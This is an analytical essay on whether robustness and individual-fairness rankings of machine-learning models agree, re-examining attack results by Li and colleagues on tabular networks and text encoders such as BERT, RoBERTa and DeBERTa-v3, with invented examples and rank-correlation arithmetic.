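The reversal between Linear A and Linear B comes entirely from pairs that were already unequal before any perturbation, which make up 4% of Linear A's pairs and 45% of Linear B's. (Linear B is perfectly accurate on the people in the test set, but not on their counterparts.) If a tester drops those pairs, the fairness failure rates become about 42% for Linear A and 18% for Linear B, and Linear B ranks first for both robustness and fairness.

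Unequal movement alone can reverse the order. Suppose Model C has the same range of scores as Linear B but gives every person and their counterpart identical scores on clean records. Model C has one extra input field, which is zero in all clean records. An attacker can set this field anywhere from −1 to 1, and the model gives it five times as much weight for the counterpart as for the person.

The attacker can still flip only the 10% of people whose scores are within 1 of zero. But the counterpart's score can move by 5, so the attacker can split every pair whose scores are within 5 of zero.

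| Model | Robustness failures | Pairs unequal before perturbation | Fairness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear A | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Linear B | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| Model C | 10% | 0% | 50% |

A fairness test on clean records would give Model C a perfect score. The robustness and fairness rankings would also still put Model C and Linear A in opposite orders if half the people in Model C's test set came from the more sensitive group. Model C's robustness failure rate would then be 30%, still below Linear A's 40%, and its fairness failure rate would stay at 50%.

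These rates assume a perfect attack. A crude one would miss many of Linear A's unequal pairs because it has to shift the score into a gap only 0.2 wide. An attack that tried only shifts of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 would split 20% of Linear A's pairs instead of 44%, but it would still split the same 55% of Linear B's. It would also find all of Linear A's robustness failures, so Linear A would appear to fail on robustness twice as often as on fairness. A coarse search combined with low reliance could therefore produce the pattern in the 2024 paper, where every model had a higher attack rate for robustness than for fairness.

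### What could change a model's reliance

*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* gives the most direct evidence that a model's reliance on protected attributes can change on its own. The researchers trained linear models on four datasets, once normally and once with the protected attributes set to zero throughout training. For every normally trained model, their verifier found a pair of inputs that differed only in protected attributes but got different predictions. In one case, changing the race of a married 60-year-old man who worked eight hours a week from "White" to "Other" moved his predicted income from above $50,000 to below it. For every linear model trained with the protected attributes set to zero, the verifier proved that no such pair existed. Accuracy barely changed. It was 82.1% both ways on the census data and fell from 76.0% to 74.8% on German credit records.

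Masking was less reliable for nonlinear models. The verifier still found unequal pairs in two of the four masked models that used a radial basis function kernel, which compares a record with stored training examples. This probably happened because the protected column was still part of the input. A nonzero value made the record less similar to every training example, which could change the prediction even though the model had learned nothing about the attribute in training.

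The way a developer encodes a sensitive field may also affect how far a perturbation moves a person. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, so all categories are equally far apart. Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of its members. In the paper's five-person example, "African-American" becomes 1, "Caucasian" becomes 1/3 and "Hispanic" becomes 0, so changing the race field from Caucasian to African-American moves the input twice as far as changing it to Hispanic.

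On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, models using either encoding of ethnicity predicted better than models without it, but they also had wider gaps between groups. Adding random noise to the target-encoded column during training narrowed the gaps, and with the strongest noise the results often matched those of models without the column. The noise plausibly made the models put less weight on ethnicity, which would also bring counterparts' predictions closer together. That last step is conjecture, because Mougan and colleagues measured only group fairness.

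Further training changes how much demographic details affect a pretrained model's output, but not always in the same direction. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) inserted demographic and socioeconomic details into descriptions of patients. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned for triage kept its original prediction in almost 96% of cases, while several general and medical models changed theirs more often. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that standard alignment training, such as reinforcement learning, improved responses overall but increased the differences in quality between demographic groups. Training on matched pairs of prompts reduced those differences.

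The fine-tuning data can determine which group benefits. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), the same pretrained model favoured different genders in Bengali sentiment analysis depending on the dataset used to fine-tune it. The model pretrained on Bengali was more malleable than the multilingual one. These are group-level results, but they make it plausible that two encoders with different pretraining would differ in their reliance after identical fine-tuning.

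Researchers can also change how much a trained model relies on an attribute such as race. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) worked with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. They recorded how its internal activations changed when they altered a person's race, then added a correction to one layer. This significantly reduced the effect of race on predicted probabilities in seven of eight combinations of correction and dataset. In one case, the average effect fell by 0.154 and accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. In the eighth combination, the effect grew by 0.165, and they suspect features correlated with race caused this.

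Such proxy features could make the two rankings disagree in a way that none of these experiments tests. Suppose working hours partly reveal gender, and training moves some weight from the gender column to the hours column. Counterparts have the same hours, so the gap between their scores shrinks. But an error in the hours now shifts both scores further. If this change reduced Linear B's reliance from 9 to 3 and raised the attacker's largest shift from 1 to 2, with the same spread of scores, robustness failures would rise from 10% to 20% while fairness failures would fall from 55% to 35%. The model would look fairer and less robust, but it might still penalise women as much as before.

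## Seven models ranked by both attack rates

Linear A, Linear B and Model C are invented, so they show only that the two rankings could disagree. In *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, Li and colleagues measured both attack rates for seven real networks, once with a separate attack for each property and once with one attack aimed at both. The two rankings mostly agree under the separate attacks. They agree much less under the combined attack, mainly because of a single model.

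### The models and the data

Five of the seven models take tabular data as input, and two take text. The tabular models include a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of fully connected layers, and Wide and Deep, which Google used to recommend apps in its Play store. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) describes the design, which joins a linear part that memorises particular combinations of features to a deep network that generalises to new combinations. The text models include BERT.

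All seven models make yes-or-no predictions about people, using four datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | 45,222 |
| Bank | Whether a bank's customer will open a term deposit | 45,211 |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 6,172 |
| ACS Employment | Whether a person has a job | 33,443 |

Li and colleagues appear to have swapped the sizes of Adult and Bank, so the first three figures come from the first version of their paper. The swap hardly matters because the two datasets are almost the same size. The complete Adult file has 48,842 records (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Adult*, 1996), but some have missing values, which probably explains the lower count.

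*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACS Employment, which is built from US census surveys, as part of a replacement for the Adult dataset. The nationwide version for 2018 has 3,236,107 records, about a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues used. The choice of sample could matter, because when Ding and colleagues trained income models on one state and tested them on another, accuracy and group fairness could each rise or fall.

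They also found that Adult's income threshold of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population in 1994 but at the 89th for women. A simple model was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women, because "no" is nearly always the right answer for them. A model trained on Adult can therefore gain accuracy by predicting "no" more readily for women, and a fairness attack exposes this kind of reliance on sex.

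The number of counterparts per person differs greatly between datasets. In the first version of the paper, the sensitive attributes for Adult were gender, age and race, with 2, 71 and 5 possible values, so each person had 709 counterparts. COMPAS had six racial categories, which gave 851 counterparts per person. Bank's only sensitive attribute was age, which gave 76. ACS Employment was not in that version, but it has columns for age, race and sex.

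Li and colleagues use a template to turn each table row into sentences for the text models. In an example from the 2026 version of the paper, an Adult record begins "The individual is 28 years old, works in the Private sector".

### A separate attack for each property

In the first comparison, Li and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to attack robustness and ADF to attack fairness. BERT was the most robust model and MLP the least:

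| Model | Robustness attack rate | Fairness attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.2662 | 0.0856 |
| MLP | 0.9864 | 0.2543 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the two rankings "differ substantially". But the rank correlation is 0.82, and 17 of the 21 possible pairs of models come in the same order both times. The disagreement has a simple pattern:

| Place on robustness | Place on fairness | Sum of d² |
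|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The same four places, with two neighbours swapped | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 (MLP) | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/336 = 0.82. That is just above the 0.79 needed for significance with seven models. The same three models take the last three places in both rankings, but in opposite order, which accounts for three of the four reversed pairs.

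Those three models are hard to rank on robustness because their attack rates all lie between 0.91 and 0.9864. Almost every attack succeeded, which left little room for differences. The correlation would be 0.93 if the three counted as tied, and 0.96 if their robustness order were reversed.

Small differences between attack rates near 1 can still be real. MLP withstood the attack on 1.36% of inputs, and a model with an attack rate of 0.91 would withstand it on 9%, more than six times as many. But the data can establish such a difference only if Li and colleagues attacked enough inputs. In the first version of the paper, they used 200 starting records for each attack. With 200 independent inputs per model, two attack rates near 0.95 would have to differ by about 4.3 percentage points for the difference to be significant. If three rates span less than 8 points, at least two of them must be closer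 than that. With 2,000 inputs, a difference of 1.4 points would be enough. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals that would show which differences are significant.

We should expect some agreement between the rankings, because a model that barely reacts to its input does well on both tests. The extreme case is a constant classifier. On Adult, it would be wrong about roughly 24% of people if it always answered "no". On the nationwide ACS Employment data, it would be wrong 43% of the time if it always gave the more common answer. Both error rates are less than half of MLP's robustness attack rate. Some of the agreement between the rankings may therefore come from insensitivity to the input, which is of little use if the model also ignores information it needs.

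The fairness ranking depends on how well ADF finds unequal pairs, and ADF may miss many of them. The fast gradient sign method made 98.64% of MLP's predictions wrong, yet ADF found unequal pairs for only 25.43% of inputs. Because counterparts rarely cross the cut-off together, a thorough search should have found many more.

Results from the first version of the paper point the same way. There, Li and colleagues tried several attacks on six-layer networks, with these average results over four datasets:

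| Attack | Designed to find | Wrong predictions | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| Auto Projected Gradient Descent | Wrong predictions | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| ADF | Unequal pairs | 31.6% | 41.8% |
| RAFair, by Li and colleagues | Both | 67.3% | 57.6% |

Auto Projected Gradient Descent takes many small steps and adjusts their size as it goes. It does not take counterparts into account, but it produced almost as many unequal pairs as ADF. RAFair produced many more than either. More than half of the unequal pairs in the ADF row had a match in the unperturbed data, where 22.6% of pairs were already unequal. A fairness ranking based on ADF may therefore depend a good deal on how the models behave before any attack.

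### One attack for both properties

RIFair, the successor to RAFair, also searches for both kinds of failure. The 2024 version, called *gradient RIFair* here, follows the model's gradients and makes the same change to both members of a pair. The 2026 version needs only the model's outputs.

The correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.32 when the same attack measured both robustness and fairness. The first comparison had used a one-step attack for robustness and a two-phase search for fairness. If that difference in tools had caused the disagreement, using one attack should have brought the rankings closer together.

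Most of the fall comes from Wide and Deep. Its robustness attack rate was 0.3134, the second lowest of the seven, and its fairness attack rate was 0.9906, the highest. The five places between those positions contribute 25 to the sum of squared differences, and the other six models together contribute only 13:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 38/336 = 0.32

The five models that rank below Wide and Deep on robustness all rank above it on fairness. Without Wide and Deep, the correlation among the remaining six models would be at least 0.77.

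Its two attack rates are extreme enough to show almost exactly how the failures overlap:

| What gradient RIFair found for Wide and Deep | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| No failure | At most 0.9% |
| An unequal pair but no wrong prediction | 67.7% to 68.7% |
| Both a wrong prediction and an unequal pair | 30.4% to 31.3% |
| A wrong prediction but no unequal pair | At most 0.9% |

For about two-thirds of the inputs, the attack could not make the prediction for the person wrong but could make it differ from the prediction for a counterpart. A robustness test misses these "right but different" failures.

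Other models show this kind of failure too. After the RAFair attack in the first version of the paper, 22.4% of the altered records had neither failure, 62.8% had one and 14.8% had both. The largest group, at 36.2%, was "right but different". These figures count one outcome per altered record. In the later experiment, an average of 2.87% of inputs could become "wrong but same" under one perturbation and "wrong and different" under another.

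The linear part of Wide and Deep may explain its result. An ordinary linear model shifts counterparts' scores equally, but Wide and Deep can use *cross-product* features, which combine columns. A feature such as "female and part-time" is 1 only when both conditions hold, so switching from full-time to part-time work would change it from 0 to 1 for a woman but leave it at 0 for a man. The same edit would then move their scores by different amounts, as in Model C.

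This is a conjecture. It holds only if the crossed columns include a sensitive attribute. A deep network can also learn similar interactions without crossed columns, so the other models could have the same weakness.

The attack's search method may also have contributed. The original attack has a mode that targets features with opposite effects on the person and the counterpart. On the six-layer networks, this mode raised accuracy from 88.3% to 95.7% and cut the share of equally treated pairs from 77.4% to 70.1%. A model with many such features would look robust and unfair, especially under an attack designed to find them. The unfairness would still be a real weakness, because the model treats those pairs unequally regardless of which method finds them.

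### Different perturbations for tables and text

The tests of BERT and MLP used different kinds of perturbation. Perturbing a table changes a fact, such as 40 working hours becoming 41. A good model's output may reasonably change in response, because a person who works 41 hours is slightly different from one who works 40. Perturbing text can change the wording without changing the fact, such as "40" becoming "forty".

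ADF also changes tables and text differently. For tables, its global phase shifts every selected column by one unit at once. One of its two methods for text replaces a single word per round, choosing from the ten most similar words in a dictionary. Those words are not always synonyms. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the candidates to replace "Jews" in an online comment included "Christians", "Muslims" and "Nazis". The task was to detect toxic comments, so some of these replacements could change the correct answer.

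The search may also be less effective on text. Zhang and colleagues report that ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory records as earlier methods on tabular data, but only 2.7 times as many on text. The baselines differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, BERT's low fairness attack rate could partly reflect an attack that works less well on text.

If text is harder to attack than tabular data, both of BERT's attack rates will be too low relative to MLP's. That would make the two rankings agree more, because the text models would move up in both. The correlation of 0.82 might then overstate how closely robustness and fairness are related among models that face the same perturbations. The best comparison would rank the five tabular models separately from the two text models, although five models give even less statistical power than seven.

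Even among the tabular models, the size of the allowed perturbation matters, and Li and colleagues do not report it. In the first version of the paper, 20 steps of 0.01 with Auto Projected Gradient Descent made 56.6% of predictions wrong. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that several smaller steps work better. Yet in the later experiment, the one-step method made more than 91% of predictions wrong for three models. Either those models were much more fragile or the step was much larger. A smaller step would bring the attack rates further below 100% and might change the order of the last three models.

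### What pooling the datasets can hide

Each published attack rate combines results from all four datasets. If every record counts equally, Adult and Bank make up about 70% of the total and COMPAS less than 5%. If every dataset counts equally, COMPAS makes up 25%. A model that failed on every COMPAS record and nowhere else would have an attack rate of about 0.05 by the first method and 0.25 by the second.

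Pooling can even create a disagreement between robustness and fairness that does not exist in any of the datasets. Here is an invented example with two models and two datasets of equal size:

| | Model P: robustness attack rate | Model Q: robustness attack rate | Model P: fairness attack rate | Model Q: fairness attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
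| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The robustness and fairness rankings agree within each dataset, with P ahead on both properties in the first and Q ahead on both in the second. But on average across the two datasets, P is more robust and Q is fairer, because P's lead in the first dataset is mostly in robustness and Q's lead in the second is mostly in fairness.

This could explain some of the reversals between the seven models, but not Wide and Deep's high fairness attack rate, because an average of 0.9906 over four equally weighted datasets requires a rate above 0.96 on each. Its average robustness attack rate of 0.3134, however, could come from similar rates on every dataset, or from a rate of 1 on one dataset and about 0.08 on each of the others. In the second case, Wide and Deep would be among the least robust models on one dataset but still rank second overall.

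Li and colleagues do not report random seeds either, so their results do not show whether a second Wide and Deep network, trained on the same data with a different seed, would behave the same way. The experiment's support for the third premise, that real models rank differently on robustness and fairness, therefore comes mainly from one network under one attack. The other six models are closer to the opposite pattern, in which more robust models are usually also fairer.

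## Four language encoders whose order depends on the attack's goal

The seven-model experiment used both tables and text, and most of its disagreement came from a single network. For the 2026 version of their paper, published at the data-mining conference KDD, Li and colleagues tested four models that all read text and used the same kind of word replacement in every attack. The robustness and fairness rankings disagreed again, but the size of the disagreement, and even the sign of the correlation, depended on which failure the attack was designed to cause.

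### The models and the texts

The four models are encoders, networks that turn text into a list of numbers, which a final layer uses to predict a label. BERT came out in 2018. RoBERTa (2019) keeps BERT's design but was trained longer on more text. DistilBERT (2019) is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, and DeBERTa-v3 (2021) changes both the architecture and the pretraining task.

| Dataset | Texts | What the model predicts |
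|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Professional biographies | The person's occupation |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | Whether the comment is toxic |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Whether the review is positive |
| Adult | Census records, which a language model wrote out as sentences | Whether the person earns more than $50,000 |

Li and colleagues build a counterpart by finding words about gender, sexuality, religion, race or disability and swapping each for another word of the same type. For example, an economist's biography that begins "He specializes in development economics" now begins "She specializes in development economics", and only the pronouns change in the rest.

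This method may make all four models look fairer than they are. Many film reviews contain no sensitive word, so the "counterpart" is an exact copy, and a model will always give both the same prediction after identical edits. If the researchers kept such reviews in the test set, they raised every fairness score. The published procedure also replaces each sensitive word with a single randomly chosen alternative, so an attack has far fewer counterparts to try than in the seven-model experiment.

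### Separate attacks for robustness and fairness

Li and colleagues measured robustness with TextFooler and fairness with MAFT and ADF. Each attack could change only the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that mattered most to the prediction, and could replace them only with synonyms that met the same standard. The table gives resistance rates, so higher is better. The last column is for black-box RIFair, which succeeds if it causes either kind of failure.

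| Model | Robustness (TextFooler) | Fairness (MAFT) | Fairness (ADF) | Both (RIFair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.717 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.574 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.592 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.704 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.605 |
| RoBERTa | 0.700 | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.580 |

DistilBERT is the most robust, BERT is the fairest, and DeBERTa-v3 does best against the joint attack. With ADF as the fairness test, the squared rank differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so

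ρ = 1 − 6 × 10/60 = 0

With MAFT, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 swap the last two places on fairness, and ρ drops to −0.4. The two models are only 0.001 apart in both columns. The fairness range is 0.6 percentage points and the robustness range is 1.7. With ranges this small, chance could have produced much of either order.

A robustness resistance of about 0.7 is high against TextFooler. When Jin and colleagues introduced the attack, it cut BERT's accuracy to between 6.6% and 19.3% on five classification datasets. The 20-token limit probably explains little of the difference, because the original attack changed only about 3 to 13 words per text on three of those datasets. The choice of synonyms is a more likely reason, since Jin and colleagues started from the 50 nearest words in a word-embedding space, a looser standard than Li and colleagues used.

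The fairness attacks, MAFT and ADF, succeeded on fewer than 3% of inputs, while TextFooler, a robustness attack, succeeded on about 29%. An ideal fairness attack should usually succeed at least as often as an ideal robustness attack. Word replacement makes this less certain, but the tenfold gap still suggests that the fairness attacks were weak.

MAFT and ADF were both built for tabular data. MAFT estimates gradients by changing the input in tiny steps, such as the 0.001 in an example from Wang and colleagues, and words can't be changed by such small amounts. To use ADF on text, Li and colleagues had to replace the model's real gradients with TextFooler's word-deletion scores.

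The joint attack, RIFair, can be used to check how much the separate attacks missed. If every attack found every failure, RIFair's rate could not exceed the sum of the other two. For BERT, TextFooler's 28.7% and MAFT's 2.3% add up to 31.0%, but RIFair found a failure for 40.8%. So at least 9.8% of inputs have a failure that neither TextFooler nor MAFT found. For the other three models, this minimum is between 7% and 11%. Some of the extra failures exist only because RIFair is allowed to word the two texts differently.

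### How black-box RIFair works

RIFair attacks a pair of texts as follows:

1. **Rank the tokens.** It deletes each token from the person's text in turn and records how much the output changes. The tokens that change it most come first.
2. **Propose synonyms.** A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests 10 to 20 synonyms for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in the texts. Rarer tokens stay as they are.
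3. **Filter them.** A second model estimates the probability that the original sentence entails the edited one, and the probability that the edited one entails the original. RIFair keeps a synonym if the product of the two is at least 0.8. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 pass, with a product of 0.81, while 0.95 and 0.80 fail.
4. **Try the extremes.** For each text, RIFair picks out the synonym that makes the model most confident in the correct answer and the one that makes it least confident. Two choices for each text give four combinations.
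5. **Keep the best combination and move on.** RIFair scores the four combinations and keeps the best one if it improves on the score so far. It then goes to the next token, and stops once it has caused the failure it was looking for.

The score in step 5 determines which failure that is:

score = a × (person's loss) + b × (counterpart's loss) + c × (gap between the predictions)

RIFair looks for the lowest score. A plus sign on a term therefore pushes that quantity down, and a minus sign pushes it up. Three settings of the signs give three different attacks:

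| Target | Person's loss (a) | Counterpart's loss (b) | Gap (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right but different | + | − | − |
| Wrong but same | − | − | + |
| Wrong and different | − | + | − |

Suppose that in the loan example the filter accepts two replacements for "car". The bank should approve both applicants, and the cut-off is still 0.50:

| Replacement | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|
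| "vehicle" | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| "auto" | 0.47 | 0.52 |

RIFair gets "right but different" by writing "vehicle" in both records, and "wrong and different" by writing "auto" in both. It gets "wrong but same" by writing "auto" in her record and "vehicle" in his, which gives 0.47 and 0.49. All three failures involve the same model, people and synonyms, and which one occurs depends only on the signs.

Li and colleagues show this with the Adult record of a Black woman and her American Indian counterpart, the pair whose capital gains they worded differently. The model at first correctly predicts that neither woman earns more than $50,000. After edits that include "Lady" for "Female" and "USA" for "United-States", it wrongly predicts a high income for the Black woman. The counterpart's text uses "Feminine" and "United States" instead, and the model's prediction for her stays correct, so the result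 is "wrong and different". In another version, both texts use "Lady" and "USA", along with a clumsy phrase about capital gains, and the model is wrong about both women.

### Three targets, three correlations

Li and colleagues ran RIFair once for each target and measured robustness and fairness resistance every time:

| Model | Right but different: robustness | Right but different: fairness | Wrong but same: robustness | Wrong but same: fairness | Wrong and different: robustness | Wrong and different: fairness |
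|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.700 | 0.958 | 0.710 | 0.799 |
| RoBERTa | 0.932 | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.951 | 0.733 | 0.801 |
| DistilBERT | 0.938 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.953 | 0.720 | 0.787 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.730 | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.832 |
| Average | 0.932 | 0.819 | 0.713 | 0.939 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

The rank correlation between robustness and fairness is

- −0.4 when the target is "right but different",
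- −1.0 when it is "wrong but same",
- 0.8 when it is "wrong and different".

So the same four models, under the same attack, have rankings that are exact opposites or nearly identical. All that changed was the signs.

On average, attacks aimed at "right but different" leave robustness at 0.932 and lower fairness to 0.819, while attacks aimed at "wrong but same" lower robustness to 0.713 and leave fairness at 0.939. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that either measure alone can miss a failure. They are right, but it is much weaker evidence that the models themselves trade robustness against fairness.

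### What the target builds in

RIFair leaves one edited pair per input, so the published rates are enough to work out how often each of the four outcomes occurred. These are averages over the four models:

| Target | Right and same | Right but different | Wrong but same | Wrong and different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but different | 75.1% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Wrong but same | 69.3% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 4.1% |
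| Wrong and different | 72.9% | 0.1% | 7.6% | 19.5% |

When an attack aims to make the predictions for both people wrong but equal, every success counts as a robustness failure and none counts as a fairness failure. The gap between 0.713 and 0.939 therefore mostly reflects the attack's goal.

That explains the averages, but not why the order of the models reversed completely. The reversal probably comes from attacks that only partly succeeded. When RIFair aims at "wrong but same" and flips only one of the two predictions, it leaves an unequal pair, which counts against fairness. This happened most with DeBERTa-v3. The attack made 20.9% of DeBERTa-v3's pairs "wrong but same", against 25.5% to 26.3% for the other models, and left 10.5% unequal, against 4.2% to 4.9%. The total share of inputs with a failure was almost the same for all four models, between 30.2% and 31.4%. Resisting a flip of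 both predictions is hardly a fault, but it partly explains why DeBERTa-v3 ranked first on robustness and last on fairness.

Under the "right but different" target, RIFair tries to keep the person's prediction right, so the robustness score does not measure resistance to attack. Nearly all the remaining wrong answers are "wrong but same". Most of them are probably texts that the model misclassified before the attack and that no synonym could correct. If so, the 0.932 score is closer to an accuracy score.

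The robustness ranking of the four encoders depends on the attack's target. Under "right but different", the order is BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3. Under the other two targets, it is exactly the reverse. Two robustness rankings from the same attack on the same models thus have a correlation of −1.0, so a correlation of −0.4 between robustness and fairness doesn't tell us much.

A better comparison would take robustness from an attack that tries to make the person's prediction wrong, and fairness from one that tries to make the pair's predictions differ. The "wrong and different" attack tries to do both, and its robustness and fairness scores have a correlation of 0.8. Taking robustness from "wrong but same" and fairness from "right but different" gives 0.4. DeBERTa-v3 ranks first on both properties in either comparison. This may be partly because the model that filters the synonyms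 is also a DeBERTa-v3, and the two may treat the same words as equivalent. The negative correlations between targeted scores appear only when one of the two scores comes from an attack that tries to preserve the property that score measures.

It would be tempting to conclude that the rankings really agree, but TextFooler spoils that. Since robustness is a worst case, the best estimate for each model is the lowest resistance that any attack achieved. TextFooler found more wrong answers than RIFair did for DeBERTa-v3 and RoBERTa. Assuming that all the attacks ran on the same inputs, the lowest figures are:

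| Model | Lowest robustness resistance | Lowest fairness resistance |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.707 | 0.787 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.704 | 0.832 |
| BERT | 0.700 | 0.799 |
| RoBERTa | 0.700 | 0.801 |

The four models are now within 0.7 percentage points of each other on robustness, and the correlation turns slightly negative. On fairness, DeBERTa-v3 leads by about 3 points. The experiment provides some evidence that DeBERTa-v3 is the fairest of the four under these edits, but almost none for ranking them on robustness.

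In the lowest fairness figures, RIFair split 18% of pairs when it aimed at "right but different" and about 20% when it aimed at "wrong and different", around seven times as many as either of the fairness attacks, MAFT and ADF, found.

### Large language models

The newest of the four encoders dates from 2021, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on large language models. The two closest studies, both from 2026, measure sensitivity to identity alongside a more general kind of instability, but they aren't replications because neither searches for a worst-case perturbation.

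Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked whether changing a patient's gender affects a model's answers more than rewording the text does. They gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would look like serious unfairness.

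They did find a real gender effect on Bias in Bios, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used. Qwen3-32B classified each of 4,472 biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, that gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

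In the linear model from earlier, a reliance g on the sensitive attribute adds g / L to the fairness failure rate, where L is the range of scores. If the log-odds were spread evenly, a standard deviation of 15 to 20 would mean a range of about 52 to 69, and a reliance of 0.5 would add less than 1 percentage point. If other large language models are similar, and if the same edit moves both texts about equally, each model's robustness and fairness failure rates should be close, and the two rankings should mostly agree. Nobody has tested either assumption, and a worst-case attack might well find edits that move the two texts by very different amounts.

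In the second study, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 language models grade call-centre agents on 3,000 real transcripts. They then changed details that should not affect the grade, such as the agent's name, religion or past performance scores. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed, depending on the model. Past scores are not a sensitive attribute, so this test covers more than individual fairness.

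Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also report a baseline they call robustness, which appears to measure how often a verdict changes between runs without an attack. The changed details flipped 5.41% of Claude 4 Sonnet's verdicts, against a baseline of 1.33%, and 10.88% of DeepSeek-R1's, against a baseline of 9.00%. On the raw flip rates, Claude 4 Sonnet looks about twice as fair. Subtracting the baselines reverses the order, leaving 4.1 points for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. Subtraction is a crude correction, but it suggests that much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent unfairness was ordinary instability.

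## How much of the disagreement comes from the attack and from chance

An attack proves only the failures it finds, so an attack rate understates a model's real failure rate, and by more for some models than for others:

attack rate = real failure rate × share of the failures that the attack finds

Suppose one model fails on 60% of inputs and the attack finds half of those failures, while another fails on 40% and the attack finds nine-tenths of them. The attack success rates are 30% and 36%, so the weaker model ranks as more robust. A ranking by attack success rate therefore depends on both how weak each model is and how well the attack suits it.

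This may have happened to Wide and Deep, which accounts for most of the disagreement among the seven models. Its robustness attack rate under gradient RIFair was 31%, the second lowest, but the fast gradient sign method made at least 91% of its predictions wrong, which ranked it sixth. If both attacks could make the same changes to a record, gradient RIFair missed about two-thirds of the failures that the simpler attack found. Wide and Deep would then be neither robust nor fair, and its robustness and fairness rankings would hardly disagree.

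The fast gradient sign method may instead have made larger changes. In that case, the two scores measure robustness to changes of different sizes, and Wide and Deep is robust only to the changes that gradient RIFair made.

### Two attacks on each property

The seven models take these places under the four measures, with 1 the best:

| Robustness, fast gradient sign | Robustness, gradient RIFair | Fairness, ADF | Fairness, gradient RIFair |
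|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BERT) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 (Wide and Deep) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 (MLP) | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Comparing every column with every other gives six rank correlations:

| | Robustness, fast gradient sign | Robustness, gradient RIFair | Fairness, ADF | Fairness, gradient RIFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness, fast gradient sign** | – | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
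| **Robustness, gradient RIFair** | 0.50 | – | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| **Fairness, ADF** | 0.82 | 0.32 | – | 0.86 |
| **Fairness, gradient RIFair** | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.86 | – |

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to read such a table, the *multitrait-multimethod* test. A researcher measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the results. Two measures of the same property should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of a different property. If they don't, at least one of them probably measures something other than what its name suggests.

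Robustness fails this test because its two measures correlate at 0.50, while one of them, robustness under the fast gradient sign method, correlates at 0.82 and 0.96 with the two measures of fairness. Fairness nearly passes, since its two measures correlate at 0.86, which is higher than three of the four correlations between robustness and fairness but lower than the 0.96.

All three low correlations involve robustness under gradient RIFair. The other three rankings, one of robustness and two of fairness, correlate with one another at 0.82 or more. The disagreement among the seven models is therefore between one robustness ranking and the other three rankings, not between robustness and fairness, and it comes largely from where Wide and Deep ranks. Without that network, the two robustness measures correlate at 0.77, and robustness under the fast gradient sign method ranks the remaining six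 models in the same order as fairness under gradient RIFair.

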